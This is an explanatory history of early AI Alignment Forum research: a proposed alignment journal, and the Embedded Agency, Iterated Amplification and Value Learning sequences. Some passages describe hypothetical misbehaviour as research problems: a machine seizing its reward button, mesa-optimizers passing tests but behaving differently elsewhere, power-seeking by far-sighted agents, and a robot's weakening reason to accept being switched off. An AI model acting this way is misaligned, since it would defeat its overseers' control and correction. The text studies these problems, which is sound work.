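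Others doubted that the Forum could produce enough good reviews. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, a discussion of how the site might organise them, one participant said that comments on LessWrong and the Forum did not handle details very well, and that typical commenters did not know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper. The discussion also included the argument that reviewers would have to reason better than the authors, which seemed unlikely. A supporter of reviews admitted that writing them might not be worth the time of the most qualified people, who had already spent many hours arguing about the same posts. The founders had expected readers' votes and comments to serve as peer review, but a specialist needs many hours to check a difficult argument in detail, and neither site paid for that time.

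### The Alignment Journal

In 2026 Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced a journal for alignment research, an idea the Forum's founders had decided against in 2018. According to the Alignment Journal, online publication is extremely fast and a few posts attract close scrutiny, but most work never gets a thorough expert review. Universities do not count forum comments as formal review, so specialists get little credit for writing them. The organisers chose a journal over a conference because they wanted to publish throughout the year, avoid the work of running an event, and find reviewers in neighbouring fields.

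The journal plans to pay its reviewers, probably between $500 and $2,000 for each paper. One suggested scale, in dollars, is

Payment = q × (100 + 20p) + 100w + 300a

Here p is the number of pages, and w is the number of weeks the review arrives before a four-week deadline. The multiplier q is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, and a is 1 if the reviewer also writes a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper that arrives a week early would earn $600. An excellent review of the same paper, two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,500.

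The organisers expect to spend about $3,000 on reviewers per paper. At that price, reviewing the Forum's first 2,000 posts would have cost $6 million, while the team that rebuilt LessWrong had started with $90,000. The founders could not have afforded such a journal in 2018, whatever they thought of peer review. Many of those posts were short notes or half-finished ideas that did not need a referee.

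The journal will announce papers under review on the Forum and elsewhere, and any researcher can volunteer to review one. The organisers want authors and reviewers to talk as they would in a private forum thread, with an editor as moderator. The reviewers' comments will be confidential, because the organisers think people criticise more honestly in private. Readers will get the public summary instead, which may give a reviewer's conclusions without the author's replies.

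The journal may also have trouble reaching academics. One reader thought the Alignment Journal's first announcement was written for LessWrong, and pointed to phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact". One of the organisers replied that they tended to talk that way but would try to sound more conventional. Another reader asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy. An organiser worried that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new technical journal, though he saw no point in founding one that excluded the work that mattered.

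The journal's organisers first hoped to take submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. *The Alignment Journal* (2026), a later update, reports that they had begun to invite selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Donors had paid for the first year. Paul Christiano was one of the advisers, and Vanessa Kosoy, a three-time winner of the AI Alignment Prize, was a senior editor. Other editors came from universities, among them Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Andrew Saxe, who studies the theory of learning at University College London. If these editors bring in reviewers from their own fields, the journal could reach people who would never have posted on LessWrong in the hope of promotion to the Alignment Forum.

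The journal's editors, whose update appeared on the Forum, will reject much of what people post there. They want results that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared, such as theorems, formal frameworks or precise conceptual arguments. They intend to reject research agendas without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and surveys that do not synthesize their material in depth. A researcher with an early idea or a plan for future work would still need to publish it elsewhere.

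## Two sequences published at the Forum's launch: Embedded Agency and Iterated Amplification

When the AI Alignment Forum opened on 29 October 2018, the LessWrong team began publishing three sequences for people who wanted to start alignment research. The launch notice on MIRI's blog described them as introductions to some of the field's most important ideas, and the team had planned them with researchers who worked on those ideas. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI wrote *Embedded Agency*, about the theory of agents. Paul Christiano of OpenAI assembled *Iterated Amplification*, about a way of training AI systems. Rohin Shah compiled the third, on value learning.

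The team planned to release about one post a day for six to eight weeks. *Embedded Agency* came first, and Christiano's posts then came out between Shah's. According to an early index of Christiano's *Iterated Amplification*, a new post would come out every two or three days. The schedule slipped, and his last two posts were due on 2 and 8 February 2019, more than three months after the launch.

Demski and Garrabrant wrote new text and drew new pictures for *Embedded Agency*, though most of the problems they described were old. Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* (2018) had a preface and 22 posts in five parts. Many of the posts had already appeared on his blog, including *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) and "Learning with catastrophes" (2016). In the preface, Christiano offered the sequence to readers who wanted something more structured than the blog.

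### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) contrasts Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and is smart enough to hold the whole game in his head. If he isn't sure which game it is, he can imagine every possible one and rule out the ones that don't fit as he plays. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

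Alexei stands for AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI predicts by Solomonoff induction, which gives each possible program ℓ bits long an initial weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program starts at 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program at about one in a million. AIXI then takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, and in the model, the agent is outside the world it reasons about. Emmy is smaller than her world, is made of the same sort of parts, and can alter herself, and her own choice is one of the facts about that world.

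Demski and Garrabrant divided the difficulties of Emmy's position into decision theory, world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. They warned that the four overlap.

### Why an agent might take $5 instead of $10

For decision theory, their main example is an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It knows its own program, which has two steps:

1. Spend some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5 I get x, and if I take $10 I get y", where x is greater than y.
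2. If the search finds one, take the $5. Otherwise, take the $10.

The program can go wrong even though taking $10 really does bring $10. The problem comes from the statement P: "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get $0". If P were provable, the search would find the proof, and the agent would take the $5 and get $5, making the first half of P true. The second half would also be true, because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent did not take the $10. So if P is provable, P is true.

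The agent can work all of this out about itself. A result in logic called Löb's theorem then applies. With □ meaning "it is provable that", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, one can prove P. So if the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof of P and takes the $5. It never tests its belief that the $10 is worthless, because it never takes the $10.

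Using probabilities does not remove the difficulty. The usual formula for what would happen after an action divides by the probability of that action, so if the agent is certain it will not take the $10, the formula gives 0/0. One remedy is to make the agent occasionally act at random to learn what its other options lead to. But a random act can have different consequences from a habit. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper that lightly rewrites the sequence, Demski and Garrabrant imagined someone applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. An applicant with a settled willingness to steal would not get the job, even though a single unpredictable theft might go unpunished.

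The example shows a gap in the theory of what it means to choose. People choose the $10 without trouble, yet every attempt to write down how they do it seemed to run into a problem like this one. The researchers were not worried that a future machine would lose $5 in this way.

### The other three problems

Emmy's second difficulty is that she can't store even one complete description of a world that contains her. All her hypotheses are therefore wrong in some respect, and ordinary Bayesian learning can fail when the truth is not among the options. Suppose she believes a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, when it is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Over many flips, heads will sometimes be well ahead and tails at other times, so she will move between near certainty in one wrong answer and near certainty in the other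 without ever settling.

Her predictions are less affected than her beliefs. If she starts with equal trust in both hypotheses, her total score for predicting the tosses can't fall more than one bit behind that of the better hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant pointed out that this kind of guarantee covers only predictions. Her estimates of averages or hidden causes, which she needs to decide what to do, can still be badly wrong.

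Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds or becomes something cleverer than itself. Suppose programmers reward a machine by pressing a button whenever it does something they like. A clever enough machine will notice that it can get more reward by seizing the button than by pleasing them. Daniel Dewey had proposed that a machine should use its current estimate of the goal to judge each plan. A plan to tamper with that estimate would then look bad. But if the goal is to satisfy people's wishes, the machine might still give them a drug that makes them wish only for more of the drug.

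Quantilization, a milder remedy, has the machine choose at random from the better actions in a trusted set. If its estimates for the whole set are off by c on average, and it chooses from the best fraction f, it will overrate its choice by at most c/f on average. With an average error of 0.1 points, choosing from the best tenth limits the expected overestimate to 1 point, and choosing from the best hundredth limits it to 10. Whoever sets f can always get apparently better results by lowering it, at the risk of a larger overestimate. The machine also has no particular reason to build the same restraint into its successors.

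Subsystem alignment is about conflict within a single agent. A machine that builds houses may assign the stairs to a subsystem whose only goal is to build stairs, and that subsystem might fill the house with them. The conflict can also arise by accident. A developer who searches through many possible programs for one that makes good pizza may find one whose goal is to knead dough, and which passes every test in the developer's kitchen but behaves differently elsewhere. Demski and Garrabrant called such a program a mesa-optimizer, an optimizer produced by another optimizer.

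### The drawings and their readers

Most Forum readers first saw "Embedded Agency" as a set of hand-drawn colour pages, in which Alexei and Emmy are small robots. The longer text version came out alongside it. One reader complained that the pictures loaded more slowly than he could read them, and the site's programmers compressed them to about a fifth of their size.

MIRI's work had a reputation for being impenetrable, and many of the comments were unusually grateful. Several readers said they now understood what MIRI was working on, one of them for the first time. Another wrote that the decision theory problems people had debated on LessWrong for years finally made sense as consequences of agents being part of their world. A novelist with no technical background found the sequence easy to follow. The moderator who curated the first post compared it to Yudkowsky's original essays because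 it combined theoretical results with explanations that were useful elsewhere. People who gave up after the first page were less likely to comment, so the comments don't show how the average reader reacted, but those who did comment were specific about what had become clearer to them.

Garrabrant explained that Embedded Agency mostly repackaged problems MIRI had previously presented as a list of things it wished it understood about aligning AI. He and Demski presented them as parts of a single mystery, how an agent can exist inside the world it acts on. The sequence won an award in the fourth round of the AI Alignment Prize.

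### Objections to Embedded Agency

One commenter argued that Embedded Agency made a simple matter complicated by confusing the definition of intelligence with the practical problem of building it. Hutter had already proposed versions of AIXI that a computer could run. Real agents have observations and probabilities, the commenter wrote, and have no use for proofs about themselves. The 2019 text contains a partial answer. Demski and Garrabrant compared themselves to a theorist whose abstract model explains something about the programs people run, even though no programmer would ever run the model itself. They considered AIXI inadequate because it leaves out problems that every real agent has, such as being smaller than its world, and an approximation of AIXI that needs less computation leaves them out too.

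Another reader did not see why Emmy could not use Bayesian reasoning, since a hypothesis can be useful without being perfectly true. Someone replied that the next part, published that day, was about this question. The reader had a point, since Emmy's predictions remain tolerable in the coin example, but she runs into trouble when she has to rely on her beliefs for anything besides prediction.

A third reader asked how much of the whole alignment problem the sequence covered. Garrabrant declined to give a number. He compared his work to science and most other alignment research to engineering, and said his work was more likely to help if advanced AI was still a long way off. He said he was trying to find out what the other large parts of the problem were.

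Christiano had already sharply criticized MIRI's approach in May 2018, in his reply to Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He expected research on decision theory and related subjects to help a little, but he thought the hardest problems with his own method would also affect any method that came out of MIRI's research. Working on the theory first therefore looked to him like "procrastinating on the key difficulties".

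Demski and Garrabrant substantially revised all versions in August 2020, when the text still presented the four areas as open problems. The part on mesa-optimizers had the clearest follow-up, a long paper that Evan Hubinger and colleagues, including Garrabrant, published in 2019. A draft of the paper already existed when the sequence came out. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, later had the opening post recorded as an audio lesson. By 2025 some of MIRI's researchers were working on technical ways to slow or stop AI progress, which doesn't require solving Emmy's problems.

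### How amplification and distillation work

Christiano's sequence starts from a trade-off. A system trained to achieve results that people like may find methods no person would have thought of, including harmful ones. Training it to copy a person is safer, but then it will do no better than that person. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, one of two posts in the sequence by other writers, explains how Christiano hoped to escape the trade-off by alternating two steps.

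In amplification, a person works on a task with the help of many copies of the current model, as a manager does with a staff. In distillation, developers train a new model to produce the team's answers directly. The team is better than the model but slow and expensive, and the new model is fast. In the notation of *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, with H for the person and A[n] for the model after n rounds,

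A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Suppose a town wants to know where to build a school. The starting model, A[0], can only answer small questions, such as how many children under five live north of the river.

In the first round, developers give the person moderately hard questions, such as how a school on the north side would affect traffic. She splits that question up and asks one copy of A[0] how many families would drive, another how wide the roads are, and a third when the factory shift ends. She then combines their answers. After she has done this for many questions, the developers train A[1] to answer such questions in one step.

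In the second round she gets the original question. She asks copies of A[1] about traffic, building costs and future pupil numbers at each possible site, and no longer needs to break these questions down herself. She weighs the answers and recommends a site. The developers then train A[2] on many examples of larger questions like this one, after which A[2] can recommend a site for the next town at once.

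The same person, or someone like her, directs every round. One reader of Cotra's post, thinking that each new team replaced the human, proposed a correction to her outline of the program. Another pointed out that H is always a human.

Christiano compared the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A neural network suggests promising moves, a slower search uses them to find better ones, and the developers train the network to predict the moves the search chooses. The improved network then guides the next search. *Supervising strong learners* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) formally described the general method in the same month as the Forum's launch.

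One of Cotra's readers calculated that if A[0] contributes nothing and each team consists of one person and two copies of the latest model, then A[n] imitates a group of 2^n − 1 people. That makes 7 people after three rounds and 1,023 after ten, although only one person takes part at a time.

### What has to be true

Cotra listed three conditions that she thought necessary but probably not sufficient. First, distillation must not introduce aims that the team did not have. Second, amplification must not introduce new aims either, even though the team consists of many parts. Third, some people must be able to solve any problem that a far more intelligent system could solve, given enough time, memory and helpers as clever as themselves. A reader asked whether there was any research on the third condition and received no answer. According to Cotra, the non-profit Ought was collecting evidence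 on the second and third.

The third condition would fail if some tasks can't be divided. The person in the example can ask about traffic and costs separately because each question makes sense without the other. She could not easily divide an architect's sudden insight into how a whole building should look.

Mistakes also add up as the group grows. If each member is right 99% of the time and a single error ruins the answer, a group of 7 succeeds 93% of the time, but a group of 1,023 succeeds about once in 30,000 attempts. Putting each question to three copies and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate per question from 1% to about 0.03%, which raises the larger group's success rate to 74%.

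This works only if the copies make their mistakes independently. Christiano called the remedy reliability amplification, and hoped to turn helpers that misbehave one day in a million into a group that misbehaves one day in a billion. But a cleverly misleading question that fools one copy of a model will probably fool all of them. He treated this harder case separately, as security amplification.

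### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

The main arguments about the method came before the sequence. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky argued that a system made of trustworthy parts may not itself be trustworthy. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who answers letters in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. The man cannot order the dish he would like, because he does not know what the letters are about. Likewise, if thousands of helpers each handle a fragment of a plan that none of them understands, their good intentions may have no influence on the plan.

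Yudkowsky wanted to know how helpers who each work for a single day, long enough to learn algebra, could together invent an advanced technique for training neural networks that requires calculus. He suspected they could do it only by blindly carrying out the steps of a larger program whose goal nobody had checked.

Christiano accepted that trustworthy helpers can carry out an untrustworthy process. He argued that harmful aims come from particular kinds of optimisation, so he planned to start with weak agents that had no such aims, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be divided into parts, and he proposed to settle this by finding simple tasks on which their predictions differed. The proposal was reasonable, but it shows that much of the argument depended on a question neither of them had tested.

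They also disagreed about imitation. Yudkowsky wrote that it's easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as secretly use the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. The method excited him because it might produce an exact copy of a decent person, which would have no such hidden purpose. But he expected exact imitation to be harder than doing better than the person, just as a human can outthink a pocket calculator but needs pencil and paper to imitate one.

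Christiano thought exact imitation was unrealistic and did not plan to rely on it. He wanted a stronger overseer to inspect the workings of each new model, and he wanted methods for finding the situations in which the model would behave worst. He called both hard problems that would remain even if amplification worked. *Embedded Agency* adds the related worry that someone with a large staff of copies could tell them to try every possible answer and keep the one that looks best to her, which may exploit a flaw in her judgment.

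Christiano also paid for criticism of his approach through a contest, the *Prize for probable problems*. He gave Wei Dai $5,000 for a post and discussion about how difficult it would be to learn corrigibility in small pieces, and gave a user called eric_langlois $3,000 for arguing that security amplification would be harder than it looked.

### Readers of the amplification sequence

The sequence itself attracted less argument. The Forum's index shows just under 150 comments on the sequence's 23 posts, about half of them under one post, "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'". Twelve posts have one comment or none. The index counts only comments visible on the Forum, so it leaves out some of the discussion. "Capability amplification", for example, has one comment there and eight on LessWrong.

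The old posts republished in *Iterated Amplification* still confused some readers. One reader of *Capability amplification* (2019) was very surprised to find the problem described as less tractable than the other research problems and probably a poor choice for machine learning researchers, since the rest of the sequence had made it seem central. In 2020 Chi Nguyen wrote *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* because she thought no existing explanation was both complete and easy to understand. She found Christiano's sequence hard to follow, and Cotra's post easy but limited. *Embedded Agency* seems to have served beginners better, perhaps because Demski and Garrabrant wrote it from the start as a single introduction.

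### After amplification

The first experiments were small. When describing the work for OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei called it preliminary and said later versions would probably include feedback from actual people. Christiano later left OpenAI to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC), according to the EA Forum's *Paul Christiano*.

A newcomer who found the sequence through LessWrong's getting-started advice noticed that the posts were from 2018 and that Christiano seemed to have moved on, and asked, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* Christiano replied that he still considered amplification a plausible way to train very capable systems, but that nobody had worked out a fully satisfactory version. He had come to see limits on what such systems could do and on how large a tree of questions they could really use. He had known of some of these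 problems before 2018, but not whether they would require small adjustments or a different method. They led him to imitative generalization, which rested on very similar assumptions and did not handle every case either. He was by then concentrating on the hardest of those cases.

ARC's work has since moved further from the original loop. In an account available in 2026, one of ARC's researchers described a plan that no longer depends on a person dividing a task among helpers. The plan is to study the structure that forms inside a model during training and use it to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure, even one that has never appeared in a test. Developers would then train the model to reduce that estimate.

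Other researchers have kept the idea of using one generation of systems to supervise the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) groups iterated amplification with several such techniques and calculates how well a chain of overseers might work. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time when the final system was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. A chess player with that lead scores about ten points for every one the opponent scores. This does not test Christiano's method directly, but it suggests that small steps alone do not make a chain of overseers trustworthy.

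CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, teaches amplification in its textbook with a more modern example, in which language models sort through medical studies for a team of researchers. Cotra's explanation is also still in use, and a LessWrong post from November 2025 links to it. The explanation still tells readers to assume that the first model will have nearly human-level abilities. A commenter pointed out years earlier that this was misleading and that Christiano had said he would probably correct it.

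## The Value Learning sequence

Rohin Shah compiled *Value Learning* (2018 to 2019), the third of the sequences that opened the AI Alignment Forum. He combined his own posts with older ones by Paul Christiano, Stuart Armstrong, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Owain Evans, who studied how to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Together the posts argue that learning all of human values from behaviour is extremely hard, but that a useful AI system may not need to do it.

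The first part came out in November 2018. When a reader asked for a bibliography, Shah answered that there was hardly any outside literature to list, because he had collected most of it in the sequence. Notes above the borrowed posts explained how each followed from the one before, but the posts did not always use the same terms. After reading Christiano's "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", one reader could not tell whether "goal inference" was the same thing as Shah's "ambitious value learning", which it was if one assumes unlimited data and computing power.

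### Ambitious value learning

In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), Shah defined the term as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The learned function has to capture what people care about well enough that a system far more capable than humans could use it to improve the world more than humans ever could.

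Shah at first ignored the practical obstacles and assumed that the system had unlimited computing power and access to any data. That included how a person would act in any simulated situation if given false memories of the life that led up to it. If the idea failed even under these assumptions, better engineering could not make it work.

Wei Dai objected that someone with a different past would be a different person with different values, so the results might not yield a single utility function. He suggested that the system first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then study only those lives. Shah replied that this relied on a theory of human error in which people can be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. Dai thought that he himself was almost certainly wrong about how he wanted his life to go, too.

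Any method of this kind needs such a theory, because a system can do better than people only if it knows which of their actions are mistakes. In a note above Armstrong's post, Shah asked whether machine learning could simply infer the mistakes and the values together, and summed up the answer as "Not without more assumptions."

### Three explanations of one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divided a person into two parts. The reward function R states how much she values each action in each situation. The planner p turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases and limitations. Her behaviour, or policy, is π:

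p(R) = π

An observer sees π and has to infer p and R from it. Suppose a household robot sees its owner take a biscuit instead of an apple.

| Explanation | Value of biscuit | Value of apple | How she chooses | What the robot should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | She takes what she values most | A biscuit |
| She is perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | She takes what she values least | An apple |
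| She has no values | 0 | 0 | She takes the biscuit regardless | It makes no difference |

All three explanations predict that she eats the biscuit. Watching her for longer does not help, because each can be extended to everything else she does. In any situation, whatever she does scores 1 point under the rational explanation, minus 1 under the anti-rational one, and 0 under the one without values. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and found that all three explanations still fit perfectly, as does the ordinary explanation that she wants to eat less sugar but gives in when she is tired.

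Any values at all fit her behaviour, since one can always imagine a planner that ignores them and produces the behaviour anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann connected this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. They also used an earlier theorem to show how badly the robot could do without knowing her values. Whatever it does, there are possible values by which it falls short of the best it could have done by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

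### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether the same rule would work here. They measured the complexity K of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Every explanation that fits contains the person's behaviour, because applying the planner to the values reproduces it. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three in the table come very close to this limit, since each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few more lines of code. For each of them,

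K(explanation in the table) ≤ K(simplest explanation that fits) + c

where c is a small constant.

The ordinary explanation probably needs much more information. In one experiment, how much people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values would have to state how strong each such bias is in each situation. Under AIXI's weighting, an explanation that is 20 bits longer than another starts with about a millionth of its weight. Observation can never make up the difference, because both explanations predict her behaviour perfectly.

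Even if a robot found the ordinary explanation, it could not use simplicity to reject the exact opposite values. Putting a minus sign in front of both the values and the planner leaves the behaviour the same and makes the program hardly any longer.

These results hold for programming languages in which a few basic operations are short. Someone could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest program, but they would already have to know the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann argued, but did not prove, that the ordinary explanation is more complex. They pointed out that cultures disagree about what is rational, and that even one person's view varies between occasions, so choosing one account adds information that the behaviour does not contain. The problem of reversed values remains even if they were wrong about this.

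People nevertheless guess one another's wishes every day, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and that a machine would need some too. In a later talk, *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, Shah said that the theorem covers the fully general case, while developers need only a method that works in the real world, and that finding one is "merely very, very difficult". That seems right, since the theorem rules out learning values from behaviour with no assumptions but leaves open how many would be enough.

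### What a wrong assumption does

A common assumption is that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. Suppose the robot's model gives its owner an 80% chance of picking the snack she prefers each evening. Over ten evenings, she takes the biscuit eight times and the apple twice. Each biscuit multiplies the odds that she prefers biscuits by 4, and each apple divides them by 4. Odds that began at 1:1 therefore reach 4⁶:1, or about 4,000:1. After 100 evenings at the same rate, they reach 4⁶⁰:1, where 4⁶⁰ is a number with 37 digits.

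If she has really been trying to give up biscuits, the robot is now almost certain of something false, and more data will make it more certain. Its predictions stay accurate, so an engineer who tests only those will find nothing wrong. Steinhardt's post and another on inferring values from behaviour dealt with this kind of error, in which the model is wrong about a quantity that nobody can observe directly.

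Evans and others had written programs that inferred particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, along with a person's preferences. This helps with biases the programmer has thought of. Armstrong and Mindermann also saw promise in a method that starts by assuming a person's errors are random, then adjusts its model of how the person plans to fit systematic errors. Their theorem still applies to this method, but its starting assumption at least rules out a perfectly anti-rational person.

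### Coherence and goals

The second part of the sequence was about whether an advanced AI system would have to maximise a utility function. If it did, even a small error in the function could be disastrous.

One argument that a superintelligent system would maximise expected utility starts from consistency. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A trader can sell it three swaps, leaving it with its original drink and three pence less. A system much cleverer than people would presumably not have preferences they could exploit this way. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices obey a few rules of consistency acts as if it were maximising expected utility. According to the argument, people should therefore expect a superintelligent system to be a maximiser, with the dangers this brings.

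Shah answered in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. His examples included a robot that constantly twitches. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action:

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would do a after h, and 0 otherwise

Over 1,000 steps the twitching robot scores 1,000 points, and any other behaviour would score less. Armstrong's rational explanation uses the same trick, giving a person 1 point for doing whatever she does. Nobody can exploit the robot, because it would never buy anything. Since a twitching robot and a system that seizes power can both be maximisers, we cannot tell which to expect just from knowing that a system is a maximiser.

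The trick depends on defining utility over whole histories. If utility depended only on the world's state at one moment, the agent that went round in a circle and lost three pence would clearly have done badly. But Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences would be limited in this way.

Shah described the theorem as a way of summarising choices. With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 pairs to choose between, but if the choices are consistent, 100 numbers can represent them all, and choices between gambles too. The theorem puts no limit on what those numbers are. Shah agreed that people would probably build systems with goals, and discussed their reasons in the next post. He claimed that this conclusion needs evidence about people or how they build AI, and does not follow from mathematics alone.

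### Replies to the coherence post

Ronny Fernandez replied in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) that Shah's argument was technically sound but missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Another critic thought that Shah had misread Yudkowsky, and that Yudkowsky had meant only that if a system has goals, expected utility is the right way to describe it. Shah answered that readers came away with the stronger claim whether or not Yudkowsky had made it.

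Others looked for the missing evidence in how machines work. One researcher pointed out that a machine with an unrelated, random response to every possible history would need a table larger than the physical universe. Real machines have to follow compact rules, and compact rules that produce intelligent behaviour may tend to involve goals, although twitching is also a compact rule. Alexander Turner's theorems came closer to what was needed. He showed that a far-sighted agent with randomly drawn rewards will usually try to keep its options open, which often means gaining power. This makes the twitching robot an exception, though developers do not choose rewards at random.

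The best-known reply was *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021). Katja Grace accepted that any behaviour might be what some creature wants. For example, a passenger who pays an airline and ends up where she started may have wanted the trip. But Grace argued that a real system has particular preferences, and that pressure to satisfy them more consistently changes what it does. If a delivery robot wants parcels to arrive but sometimes carries them back to the depot, whoever corrects this, the robot or its developer, makes its behaviour more goal-directed. LessWrong's moderators curated the post, which has 91 points there.

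Her argument gives a reason to expect goals only in a system that already has preferences about something, so it does not apply to a robot that only twitches. Richard Ngo objected instead that the debate lacked an explanation of what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility, since the usual definition covers every agent. He thought that a better argument that AI systems will maximise expected utility would not supply this explanation. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputed an earlier step in the argument, the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that is worse than another it could have used. Some readers thought the post was wrong. One wanted a stronger case against completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare any two outcomes.

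The logical point has held up better than the practical reassurance one might take from it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary from the research project that published Grace's essay, also states that coherence fits any behaviour and does not logically require goals. But a later commenter objected that training which rewards results would remove any preference for going round in circles. Someone replied that this is a good reason to expect systems that care about outcomes, and that Shah had only asked people to state such a reason. Shah himself came to expect goal-directed systems more, because he now thought developers had a better chance of reaching general AI by scaling up deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards. He had doubted this when he wrote the sequence.

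### Narrow value learning

The third part, on narrow value learning, appeared in January and February 2019. A narrow value learning system learns what people want in a particular task and does it, without a complete theory of what they value. In his later talk, Shah counted a robot that learns to clean someone's room, and then does so reliably, as value learning. He admitted in *What is narrow value learning?* (2019) that the narrow kind, in its most general form, includes the ambitious kind, because he had defined ambitious value learning by the definition of good behaviour it produces and narrow value learning by the behaviour itself.

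One proposal was to leave the system uncertain about its reward. In the version developed at CHAI, a person knows what she wants but cannot state it fully, and the machine tries to help while learning what it is. Suppose a robot has a plan that it thinks is 70% likely to be worth 10 points to its owner and 30% likely to cost her 20. If it goes ahead, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

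If the robot lets her switch it off before it acts, and she does so exactly when the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot therefore has a reason to ask her and to leave the switch alone.

This reason weakens as the robot grows more certain, and disappears if it is sure the plan is good. The robot that misread its owner's biscuits would stop asking while it was still wrong. Learning from her answers also requires some account of how her behaviour relates to her wishes, so Armstrong's problem applies here too. The talk mentioned this difficulty and the enormous amount of computing needed to solve such problems exactly.

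Shah's post "Following human norms" considered having AI systems follow norms, such as knocking before entering a bedroom, which rule out some actions without ranking the rest. A robot can follow that norm without knowing how much its owner values privacy compared with clean sheets, and a small error about her values matters less if the robot never tries to maximise them. But norms offer little guidance on which permitted action is best, or on what to do in situations too new to have norms. Shah's conclusion to the sequence suggested that designers could also train the people who supervise an AI system, as companies train computer operators, to give feedback that is easier to learn from.

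Learning a task from people has limits of its own. In his talk, Shah recalled that AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol partly with a move no human would have played. It could find the move because the rules of Go define winning exactly. A system that learns from human judgement would not find good actions that its judges failed to recognise, and the judges may also miss bad ones. If a system assembles a novel from passages in five library books, a reader may enjoy it without noticing the plagiarism, and checking for it could mean searching the whole library. Iterated amplification was one attempt to give judges enough help to evaluate what such systems do.

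### Readers and later courses

The most technical posts in the sequence drew little discussion on LessWrong. The site's list of posts on *Value learning* shows 3 comments on the post about wrong models of human error, compared with 20 on Shah's conclusion. The coherence post drew far more attention, and more than a hundred later posts and comments link to it, the latest from May 2026. That total includes Shah's own newsletter and essays that appeared on two sites. About half as many link to his definition of ambitious value learning.

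Reading groups soon began using the sequence. On 13 February 2019, ten days after the last post, a group in Cambridge's engineering department discussed the first part, which participants were expected to have read. The notice for the meeting (Garriga Alonso, *Ambitious Value Learning*, 2019) called the approach the "traditional" agenda of AI safety and presented Shah as challenging it. That May, Shah answered questions at the AI Safety Reading Group, which put a video of the session online (CHAI, *Rohin Shah Leads Q&A on the Value Learning Sequence*, 2019). In March 2024, a strategy curriculum for MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, still linked to the definition post.

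## The LessWrong annual review and its books

In November 2019, the LessWrong team asked users to judge posts from 2018 with the benefit of hindsight. Users nominated, reviewed and voted on the posts, and the team printed a selection as a set of books. The team has repeated the review in later years.

Karma mostly reflects what people think of a post in the days after it appears. In *The LessWrong 2018 Review* (2019), Raymond Arnold wrote that careful posts often drew few comments because finding fault with them took effort or expertise. He added that votes and comments pushed writers towards controversy. Good posts slid off the front page and people forgot them. Curation did not solve this, since the moderators curated any post they thought made a good point. Arnold thought they would have curated almost nothing if they had required excellent writing, rigour and great usefulness all at once.

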